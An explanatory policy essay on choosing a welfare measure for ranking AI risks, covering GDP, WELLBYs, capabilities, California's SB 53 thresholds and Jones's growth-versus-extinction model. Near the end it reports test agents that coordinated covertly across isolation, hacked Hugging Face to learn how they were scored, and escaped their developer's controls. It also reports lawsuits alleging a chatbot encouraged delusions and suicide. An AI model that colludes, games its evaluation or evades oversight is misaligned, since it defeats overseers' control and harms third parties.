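# Which Measure of Social Flourishing Should AI Risk Governance Try to Protect?

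## How a measure of flourishing ranks AI risks

AI risk governance is the set of laws, company policies and public institutions that determine which harms from artificial intelligence developers must test for, report and prevent. The possible harms range from deaths in an AI-assisted attack to lost jobs, wrongful decisions by automated welfare systems and loneliness among people who talk mostly to chatbots. Authorities cannot give all of these equal attention, so they have to judge which are serious and which are minor. That depends on how much people would lose, so authorities need a measure of flourishing, which is a rule for assessing how well a society is doing.

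The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by writers with a background in AI, describes the same difficulty from the developers' side. Almost everyone agrees that AI should benefit humanity, but nobody can turn that goal into code or law without first defining the benefit. The essay also warns that the choice of measure affects behaviour. Governments that measure output try to increase it, and companies that measure clicks build products that are very good at holding attention.

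### Four choices in any measure

Anyone who builds a measure of flourishing must decide which goods to count, such as income, happiness, health or political freedom. Losing anything the measure leaves out scores zero, however large the loss.

The builder must also decide how to combine the good across people. The simplest rule adds it up. Another rule, leximin, ranks societies by how well their worst-off member is doing, comparing the next worst-off only to break a tie. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Equality of What?* (1979), gave an example in which the two rules disagree. Suppose two people have wellbeing of 10 and 1 in one society, and 3 and 2 in another. Addition favours the unequal society, 11 to 5. Leximin favours the more equal one, because its worst-off member has 2 rather than 1. The ranking under leximin would be the same if the 10 were a 4, because the size of the better-off person's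 loss doesn't matter. The number of people who lose doesn't matter either, so helping the worst-off person takes priority whether one other person loses or a billion do. Distributional weights, which make a loss count for more when it falls on someone worse off, are a compromise between these positions.

Measures of flourishing also differ in whose flourishing they count and over what period. Guidelines from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, summarised in IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP*, distinguish wellbeing "here and now" from wellbeing "elsewhere" (in other countries) and "later" (in future generations). A measure that covers only a country's present residents gives no weight to AI harms to people in other countries or people not yet born.

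Finally, the measure may contain a threshold. Some thresholds apply to a person's situation, as when statisticians count the share of people living on less than half the median income. Others apply to an event, as when a law covers only incidents that kill more than a set number of people. Both kinds can cause a measure to count one loss and exclude another of nearly equal size.

With these choices made, severity is a multiplication:

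**severity of a harm = probability that it happens × loss on the chosen measure if it does**

A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million units is then as severe as a certain loss of a thousand units. Two regulators who agree on every probability can still rank the same risks in opposite orders because they put different losses into the formula. The formula requires a loss with a definite size. Leximin only ranks outcomes from better to worse, and a dashboard (a set of indicators side by side, never merged into one number) gives several losses at once. A regulator who prefers either has to rank risks some other way.

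### Four families of measure

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* explains that statisticians can calculate it by adding up either spending (consumption, private investment, public expenditure, exports minus imports, and changes in inventories) or the incomes that production generates, such as wages, profits and rent. A dollar counts the same whoever spends it. GDP leaves out unpaid work at home, and Aitken (2020), in *Measuring Welfare Beyond GDP*, adds that the benefits of free digital goods are hard to measure, which matters for AI because many people use it without paying. Related measures fill some of these gaps. Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Another measure, defined in the international rules for national accounts, is household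 disposable income plus the free or subsidised services, such as health care and education, that households receive. Johnston (2024), in *Beyond GDP*, recommends publishing that figure alongside GDP as a better guide to how households are doing.

Subjective wellbeing is how people rate their own lives and feelings, usually in surveys. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides it into life evaluation (such as satisfaction with life as a whole), affect (feelings and emotions) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose). Life satisfaction is the best established of these in official statistics, and OECD figures show that close to 90% of member states collect it in nationally representative household surveys. Analysts can add up changes in life satisfaction using the WELLBY, which *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) defines as a one-point change for one person for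 one year, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10. To include deaths in a WELLBY total, analysts have to assume how satisfied the people who died would have been.

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something a person has reason to value. Sen's early examples were being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. If a faulty automated system shuts someone out of a public service, that person loses a capability, even if their spending and mood stay the same. Capabilities have no natural common unit, so an analyst who wants a single total must decide, for example, how much mobility is worth relative to political participation. Many analysts avoid this decision by reporting a dashboard of separate indicators.

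Safety metrics count deaths, injuries or damage to determine whether a harm is serious, often by setting a threshold. A major practical advantage is that investigators can usually check the count after the event. To compare deaths with money, governments use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Safety metrics do not measure how well the survivors are living.

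### The theories of wellbeing behind them

Philosophers ask the prior question of what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the answers into three groups. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so only mental states matter. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

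Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how the three theories differ. The machine would give a person, for the rest of their life, the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, without their ever knowing it was false. A hedonist has little reason to refuse. A desire theorist can object that the person wanted to write a novel and has not written one. An objective list theorist can object that the machine provides no real achievement, if real achievement is on their list. The encyclopedia cautions against treating the example as a quick refutation of hedonism, since hedonists can reply that our attachment to real achievement is a habit that tends to produce pleasure.

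Each theory has a natural partner among the measures, though none of the pairings is tight.

GDP and consumer surplus come from desire theories. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices and value in money. But how much people are willing to pay also depends on how much money they have, and some desires are poor guides to a good life. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. A theory that totals satisfied desires counts each dose as a gain. If the drug were sold, each dose would add to GDP as well. Desire theorists can answer by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, or to the desires a fully informed person would have, but market data do not distinguish those desires from others.

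Subjective wellbeing is closest to mental states, though this is truer of questions about feelings than of life satisfaction, which is a judgement. People rating their life as a whole may well compare it with the life they wanted, and their answers then reflect their desires more than their pleasure.

Capabilities resemble an objective list, except that the entries are opportunities. Objective lists are often called elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. This complaint has less force against capabilities, since a person can have the opportunity to take part in politics without using it. Safety metrics don't depend on a particular theory of flourishing, because people must be alive to feel pleasure, to satisfy most of their desires and to have nearly anything on any list, which explains much of the metrics' appeal to legislators who otherwise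 disagree.

Some wrongs fall outside all three theories. In Sen's example of equal pay, a woman may claim the same wage as men because she does the same work, without having to show that lower pay makes her life worse. An AI system that discriminates could wrong people in the same way, but a regulator who looked only at wellbeing could object only after finding a loss of wellbeing.

The Gradient essay argues that a regulator doesn't have to resolve the philosophical questions about flourishing first. It points to wide agreement on ingredients of a good life, such as close relationships, meaningful work and positive emotion, and proposes working with imperfect measures of them. That is reasonable for a product designer, who can try to improve several ingredients at once. Ranking harms is harder, because a regulator with limited staff must sometimes decide how much of one ingredient outweighs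 a loss of another, which agreement on the ingredients doesn't settle.

### From national income to its rivals

National income, the oldest of these measures in official use, came with a warning from its main author. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette directed the US Commerce Department to report on national income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) says that La Follette wanted more federal spending during the Great Depression but lacked the data to decide where it should go. The economist Simon Kuznets was "in full charge" of the work, according to the acknowledgments in the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

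Kuznets told the Senate that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", as quoted by Johnston. His report left out the unpaid services of family members because it considered them part of family life rather than business life. Kuznets also objected to treating a 30% fall in national income as a 30% fall in welfare, or a country with twice the income as twice as well off. He expected people to keep making such inferences because a definite number makes the thing measured seem simple and precisely known, and because groups in conflict find simple numbers useful in argument.

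The warning had little effect. Governments needed production statistics to mobilise for the Second World War and then to rebuild Europe, and GDP became the usual measure of national success during the long boom that followed. It is still a useful statistic. Kuznets's accounts helped governments manage a depression, as the Senate had wanted.

Sen's 1979 lecture made a philosophical case against using satisfaction, as well as income, as the measure. Its main example is a disabled man who gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as someone who is very easily pleased. A government that maximises total satisfaction will give him the smaller income, because money brings him less satisfaction. A government that equalises satisfaction will give him more, but not if he is cheerful by temperament or has learned to expect little, even though he still cannot get about. The philosopher John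 Rawls had proposed judging advantage by "primary goods", such as income, rights and liberties. By that standard the man has no special claim either, because he holds the same goods as everyone else. Sen concluded that all these approaches leave out what a person is able to do.

The case is strong evidence that goods and satisfaction are incomplete measures, but it does not show how to replace them with a single number. Sen conceded that weighting different capabilities was a serious problem, expected the weights to vary with a society's culture, and offered basic capabilities as a partial guide to equality rather than to the whole of morality. He also pointed out that an index of capabilities could be summed or ranked by leximin, just as satisfaction could, so deciding what counts as good does not settle how to combine it across people.

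Thirty years later, these criticisms reached official statistics. A commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi reported to French president Nicolas Sarkozy on 14 September 2009. INSEE's *Two years after the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report* records that the commission recommended that statisticians widen the traditional indicators of progress to include quality of life, inequality and wellbeing, and take more account of sustainability. The OECD issued its first guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing in 2013.

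### Two harms, ranked four ways

An invented example shows how much the ranking of AI risks depends on the measure of flourishing. Suppose that AI harm A kills 60 people, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 40 years at a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. AI harm B kills nobody but lowers the life satisfaction of 10 million people by 0.05 points for one year. Each harm is certain to happen unless a regulator prevents it, and the regulator can prevent only one.

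In WELLBYs the losses are:

- Harm A: 60 people × 40 years × 7 points = 16,800
- Harm B: 10,000,000 people × 1 year × 0.05 points = 500,000

B comes out about 30 times worse than A. It would be as bad as A after 12 days, and it would still rank slightly higher if it had a 4% chance of happening.

A safety metric reverses the order because it counts 60 deaths under A and none under B. With a threshold of 100 deaths, it would register neither harm. GDP may barely move in either case. In a country of 10 million people with an output of $60,000 each, the deaths of 60 average producers would remove about 0.0006% of annual output. B would lower GDP only if unhappier people worked or spent less, and any extra spending on therapy would raise it. A capability measure records a total loss for 60 people under A. Its result for B depends on why satisfaction fell. It would record a loss if 10 million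 people had each lost a little control over their lives, but not if their mood had worsened while their opportunities stayed intact.

The WELLBY result rests on assumptions, some of which critics of the unit dispute. It assumes that everyone counts equally and that a point is worth the same anywhere on the scale, however thinly the loss is spread. It also counts death as 0. If a life at 2 were no better than being dead, A's loss would shrink to 12,000. The calculation leaves out the grief of 60 families, which would increase A's loss, and does not discount future years. Discounting them at 1.5% a year would cut A's loss to about 12,600 and barely change B's. None of these adjustments comes close to closing the gap between A and B.

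Measurement error might affect the ranking, because sixty deaths are much easier to establish than a fall of 0.05 points in an average survey score. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, two yearly surveys would need about 12,800 respondents each before a fall of that size was twice its standard error. Even a clear fall would not show that AI had caused it.

But the ranking depends most on the assumption that losses can be added across people. Under leximin, A is the graver harm however many millions B touches, because the people who die in A are the worst-off. A regulator who adds up WELLBYs is making a moral judgment that enough small losses can outweigh a few deaths.

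## California's law counts deaths and dollars

California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers deaths, serious injuries and large-scale property damage, and gives no weight to small, widespread losses. Of the two hypothetical harms above, the 60 deaths could fall under the law if they all happened in one incident, but the slight fall in satisfaction among 10 million people could not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 53 as the country's first safety legislation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

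### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of the law depends on one definition. According to the enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two losses in a single incident:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

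The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Serious injuries count just as much as deaths toward the first loss, though summaries often shorten it to "50 deaths". The condition about human oversight makes the list narrower than it looks. If a criminal gang uses a model to carry out a cyberattack and supervises the model throughout, the attack is not on the list, however many people it kills. Bad medical advice given to thousands of patients is not on the list either.

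The law excludes some risks for reasons that have little to do with severity. A lawful military use of a model by the federal government could kill thousands of people and still not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute.

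A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Without that exclusion, ordinary market movements would routinely trigger the test, because a company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion whenever its share price drops by 0.1%. Lost wages are not property damage either, so the law's dollar threshold measures something different from GDP. Mass layoffs could lower GDP without damaging property, while rebuilding a wrecked power station would add to GDP even though the wreck counts as damage.

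### What developers must do

The strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

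Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

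One injury is therefore enough to make a loss of control reportable. The 50-person threshold matters most for the frameworks and assessments, where it determines which dangers a company must study and describe publicly.

SB 53 sets no maximum acceptable risk and gives the state no power to block a model. A large developer that fails to report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, adds that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

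### From 100 people to 50

The threshold was higher for much of the drafting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes a version that required more than 100 people to be killed or seriously injured. The number was 50 by September 11, when the committee considered the bill again.

That change widened the law, but others narrowed it. To answer opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. The July version also covered losses from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final version covers only losses from a single incident.

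This second change may matter more than the change in the number. Suppose a model acting on its own defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each over a year, $2 billion in total. Under the July wording, that could count as one scheme, well above the money threshold. Under the enacted wording, the attorney general would have to argue that 200,000 thefts were one incident.

### The same numbers elsewhere

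New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, first passed with a threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the exclusion of lost share value, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days.

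Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, its catastrophic threshold is also 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The post suggests that the drafters probably set the threshold as low as they thought they could get away with.

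The AI company Anthropic then circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. It uses the same figures as California's law, but to limit when the government can stop a model rather than to determine what a company must study. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a risk above the threshold was foreseeable and imminent, and that it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. In its policy framework, published that June, Anthropic had asked for a power to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That standard could cover risks that are not yet imminent.

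AI companies have set much higher thresholds in the voluntary safety frameworks they use to decide which capabilities need the strongest safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes dangerous levels of capability without setting a number of deaths.

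| Text | People | Money | Single incident required? | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | No: a scheme or course of conduct also counts | $10 million |
| SB 53, enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, final | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | $20 million |
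| FRONTIER Act | 50 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | Yes | $20 million |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Stanciuc mentions no such condition | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | No | Roughly $100 million |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions | No | Roughly $100 million |

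### Why the threshold is not a price

Dividing SB 53's $1 billion threshold by its 50-person threshold gives $20 million a person. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so California seems to value a life at twice the official rate. The gap is wider for injuries. If an agency valued a serious injury at a tenth of a death, 50 injuries would be worth $50 million, a twentieth of SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

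The drafting history is a good reason not to read the figure as the value legislators place on a life. The July version implied $10 million a person, almost exactly the official value, and the September version implied $20 million. Legislators are unlikely to have decided over the summer that a life was worth twice as much. Similarly, OpenAI's figure of roughly $100 million doesn't mean that the company values life five times as highly as California does.

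A price per life also works differently from a trigger because it allows deaths and property damage to be added together. At $20 million a person, an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would amount to $1.7 billion in losses, yet it would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds. The total also keeps rising with the number of deaths, so 5 million deaths count as 100,000 times as bad as 50. A trigger only determines whether a duty applies, and lawmakers can reasonably set it low when the duty is easy to meet or high when it is burdensome.

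Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that Anthropic's draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on life. But Mark Neely, a consultant in Sydney, argues in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that a threshold for blocking a release does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable, though it matters who sets the threshold.

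Neely's reply works well for SB 53, which leaves every duty under other laws in place. It works less well for Anthropic's draft, which, by Stanciuc's account, would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. A model about to kill 40 people would then fall below the only threshold for suspending it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the company took the threshold directly from California law, and that it does not remove companies' liability or restrict the government's other tools (quoted in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But liability would mostly help the victims' families after the deaths.

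### The case for counting deaths and damage

The 50-person figure has spread to two states and two federal proposals, which is some evidence that safety metrics appeal to legislators who disagree about what makes a life go well. It is weaker evidence that 50 is the right number, since at least one drafter copied it.

Investigators can check a death toll afterwards, but SB 53 is mainly about harms that have not happened yet. Developers must judge in advance whether a risk is "material" and whether their model would "materially contribute" to the harm, so the law's numerical thresholds are much less precise when they most need precision.

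The best argument for safety metrics may be that they restrain the regulator. An official with the power to block any model that threatened human flourishing could find grounds to block almost any model, including one whose maker had annoyed the government. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this. According to *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the US government shut the company out of its systems after it refused to let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance and lethal weapons. The company won in court, but the dispute did it serious harm.

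Restraint also has a drawback, because a fixed rule preserves whatever its drafters overlooked. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the company's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. SB 53 is a little more flexible. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, though this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

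One argument for the single-incident condition is that almost anything used by a billion people, from painkillers to ladders, contributes to 50 deaths a year, or one for every 20 million users. Without the condition, "catastrophic" would cover most successful products, and companies would have to assess every way a user might come to harm.

### What the count misses

The same condition excludes harms spread across many small incidents. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, nearly all of them in crashes that kill one or two people. A road safety agency that counted only crashes with more than 50 victims would miss almost all of these deaths. Similarly, if AI systems caused 1,000 separate accidents with ten deaths each, the 10,000 deaths would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

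The threshold of 50 also produces odd results for risks close to it. A near-certain loss of 49 lives is not a catastrophic risk, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 51 might be if a court considered it material, even though the expected toll is about half a death. Every threshold has this problem. It is tolerable when the consequence is that a safety framework leaves something out, but much harder to defend when the threshold limits the power to stop a dangerous model.

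California's definition covers non-physical harms only if they damage property. It omits job losses, deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, which Huxiu says Anthropic's draft also leaves out. European Union law, by contrast, protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

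The incident was a cyberattack with little sign of human oversight, and the agents had escaped their developer's restrictions, so the conduct fits the law's list well. The losses, however, fell short of the law's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Three months later, Huxiu observed that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident had ever reached that threshold.

OpenAI's duty to report the break-in under SB 53 would therefore rest on the provision about deception. That provision exempts a test only if its purpose was to elicit such deception, and this one tested the agents' hacking skill. California could argue that secret communication among isolated agents subverted OpenAI's controls and demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the agents had broken rules without deceiving anyone. The July 2025 draft would have made the question much easier, because it treated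 any loss of control that damaged property as a critical safety incident, however small the damage.

Even if OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, the law still requires its framework to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and the company could face a penalty if it broke its own commitments. Other laws apply more broadly. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The EU also requires companies to report serious incidents, though the scope of that duty is uncertain. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, involving the software repository RubyGems,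 and recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose so that similar cases are reported.

The Hugging Face break-in is a serious problem for a measure based on completed harm. It did little physical damage, but it was strong evidence that a developer could lose control of hundreds of agents at once. Mowshowitz argues that such incidents have strengthened the case for lower thresholds because critics can now point to real examples, and Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". But the break-in caused no casualties, so lowering the casualty threshold from 50 to 10 would not have covered it, while a rule about near misses would have.

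### The attorneys general and ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over the effects of ChatGPT. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) summarises the allegations. The states say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

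If the allegations are true, some of these harms are deaths, which a safety metric should be able to count, but they still fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Each death is a separate event, so the total could pass 50 without any single incident coming close. The definition's list of conduct also omits encouraging a suicide and giving bad medical advice. The phrase "course of conduct" in the July draft might have allowed a court to add the deaths together, but the list would still have been an obstacle. Delusions and emotional dependence would not count under either version unless they led to serious injury.

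Other laws can apply to these harms. State consumer protection law traditionally covers deception, which includes selling an unsafe product as a safe one, and it sets no minimum number of victims. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Since January 2026, another California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

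Apart from SB 243, these remedies mostly apply after someone has been hurt. SB 53 requires large developers in California to assess, before releasing a new model, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and to publish a summary of the results. It doesn't require them to assess how the model might affect suicidal users, even if more of them die.

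## Charles Jones weighs growth against extinction

A casualty threshold covers only what AI might destroy. A regulator who also wants to count what AI might add, such as higher incomes or cures for disease, has to measure the gains and the deaths on the same scale. Stanford economist Charles Jones does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by imagining an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone, and working out how long society should keep it running.

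### When to switch the AI off

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that the AI ends humanity. Jones sets g at 10% a year, about five times the US average over the past 150 years, and first tries a δ of 1%. If the AI runs for T years:

- consumption per person reaches c₀ × exp(gT), where c₀ is today's level
- humanity survives with probability exp(−δT)

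Here exp is the exponential function, which describes steady compounding. After ten years, consumption is 2.7 times as high and the chance of survival is 90%. After 40 years, consumption is 55 times as high and the chance of survival is 67%.

To keep the algebra simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone consumes the new amount forever. Utility, written u(c), is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to:

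**exp(−δT) × u(c₀ × exp(gT))**

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Now suppose society runs the AI for one more year. The expected cost to each person is δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times the utility they would lose. The benefit is g × c × u′(c): consumption rises by g × c, and each extra unit adds u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. Society should stop when the cost catches up with the benefit, which happens when:

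**v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ**

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Dividing utility by marginal utility converts it into money, and dividing the result by c gives the multiple.

Jones calculates today's v from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at around $10 million. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the agencies base their figures mainly on the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, though purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms are also evidence. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so $10 million works out to $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, and v is 6.

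With δ at 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should switch the AI on. With δ at 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should never start. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

### Why richer people should stop sooner

If v stayed at 6, a society facing a 1% risk would never switch the AI off. But v rises with income because of diminishing marginal utility: an extra $1,000 matters less to someone who already has a lot, while an extra year of life matters more. Jones uses γ to describe how fast marginal utility falls as consumption grows. When γ is 1, utility follows the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility has a ceiling.

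Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and adjusts each utility function so that v starts at 6, which makes today's utility 6 as well. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5. The table gives the best policy when g is 10% and δ is 1%, which means society stops when v reaches 10.

| Utility function | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI | Accepted risk of extinction |
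|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. By comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, society should stop using AI after less than five years. If δ is 2%, all three rows of the table drop to zero years of AI, because v already exceeds the new stopping point of 5.

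Jones doesn't work through a case in which only output matters, so the calculation here applies his formula to one. If welfare is expected output, its value after T years is c₀ × exp((g − δ)T), which grows at 10% − 1% = 9% a year. After a century, humanity has a 37% chance of being alive, but expected output is about 8,100 times today's. After 500 years, the chance of survival is below 1%, and expected output is still growing at 9% a year. Under this measure there is never a reason to stop, so extinction becomes nearly certain. Doubling δ to 2% only slows the growth of expected output to 8% a year.

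This happens because v stays at 1, so a person's death counts only as the loss of the goods that person would have consumed, however rich everyone becomes. Even if two officials agree completely about growth and danger, one who maximises expected GDP would run the AI forever, while one who uses γ = 3 would switch it off after 29 months, because they convert output into welfare differently.

That makes the choice of γ very important, but the evidence for it is indirect. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer values above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion fall there. Those estimates come from ordinary economic behaviour, and Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's willingness to shift consumption between years may be a poor guide to how humanity should view extinction.

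Their own results support taking far less risk than Jones's do. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, they would accept an immediate extinction risk of 45% under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. Much of the gap comes from how they value life today. Their published figures imply that, with γ at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. No government values life at anything near 430, so Jones's numbers better show what ordinary risk valuations imply.

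### When AI also saves lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones adds this possibility in a second model, where society either adopts AI permanently and faces a single, immediate risk of extinction, or forgoes it and grows at 2% a year. If AI raises growth to 10% without lowering the death rate, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% with γ = 2 and 1.9% with γ = 3. Even infinite consumption raises these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because utility has a ceiling. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%.

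Longer lives have this effect because both the benefit and the extinction risk are measured in years of life. In Jones's model, 1% of people die each year and each future year counts for 1% less than the last, so a life at constant wellbeing is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50 years of that wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 / 0.015 = 67 years. Survivors gain a third more life by this measure, so society could accept a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer. Diminishing marginal utility does not affect the calculation because the gain is extra years rather than extra goods.

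Part of the gain in the model comes from a larger population, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future, and so to later generations, lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth but raises it if AI lowers mortality, in some cases to above 90%.

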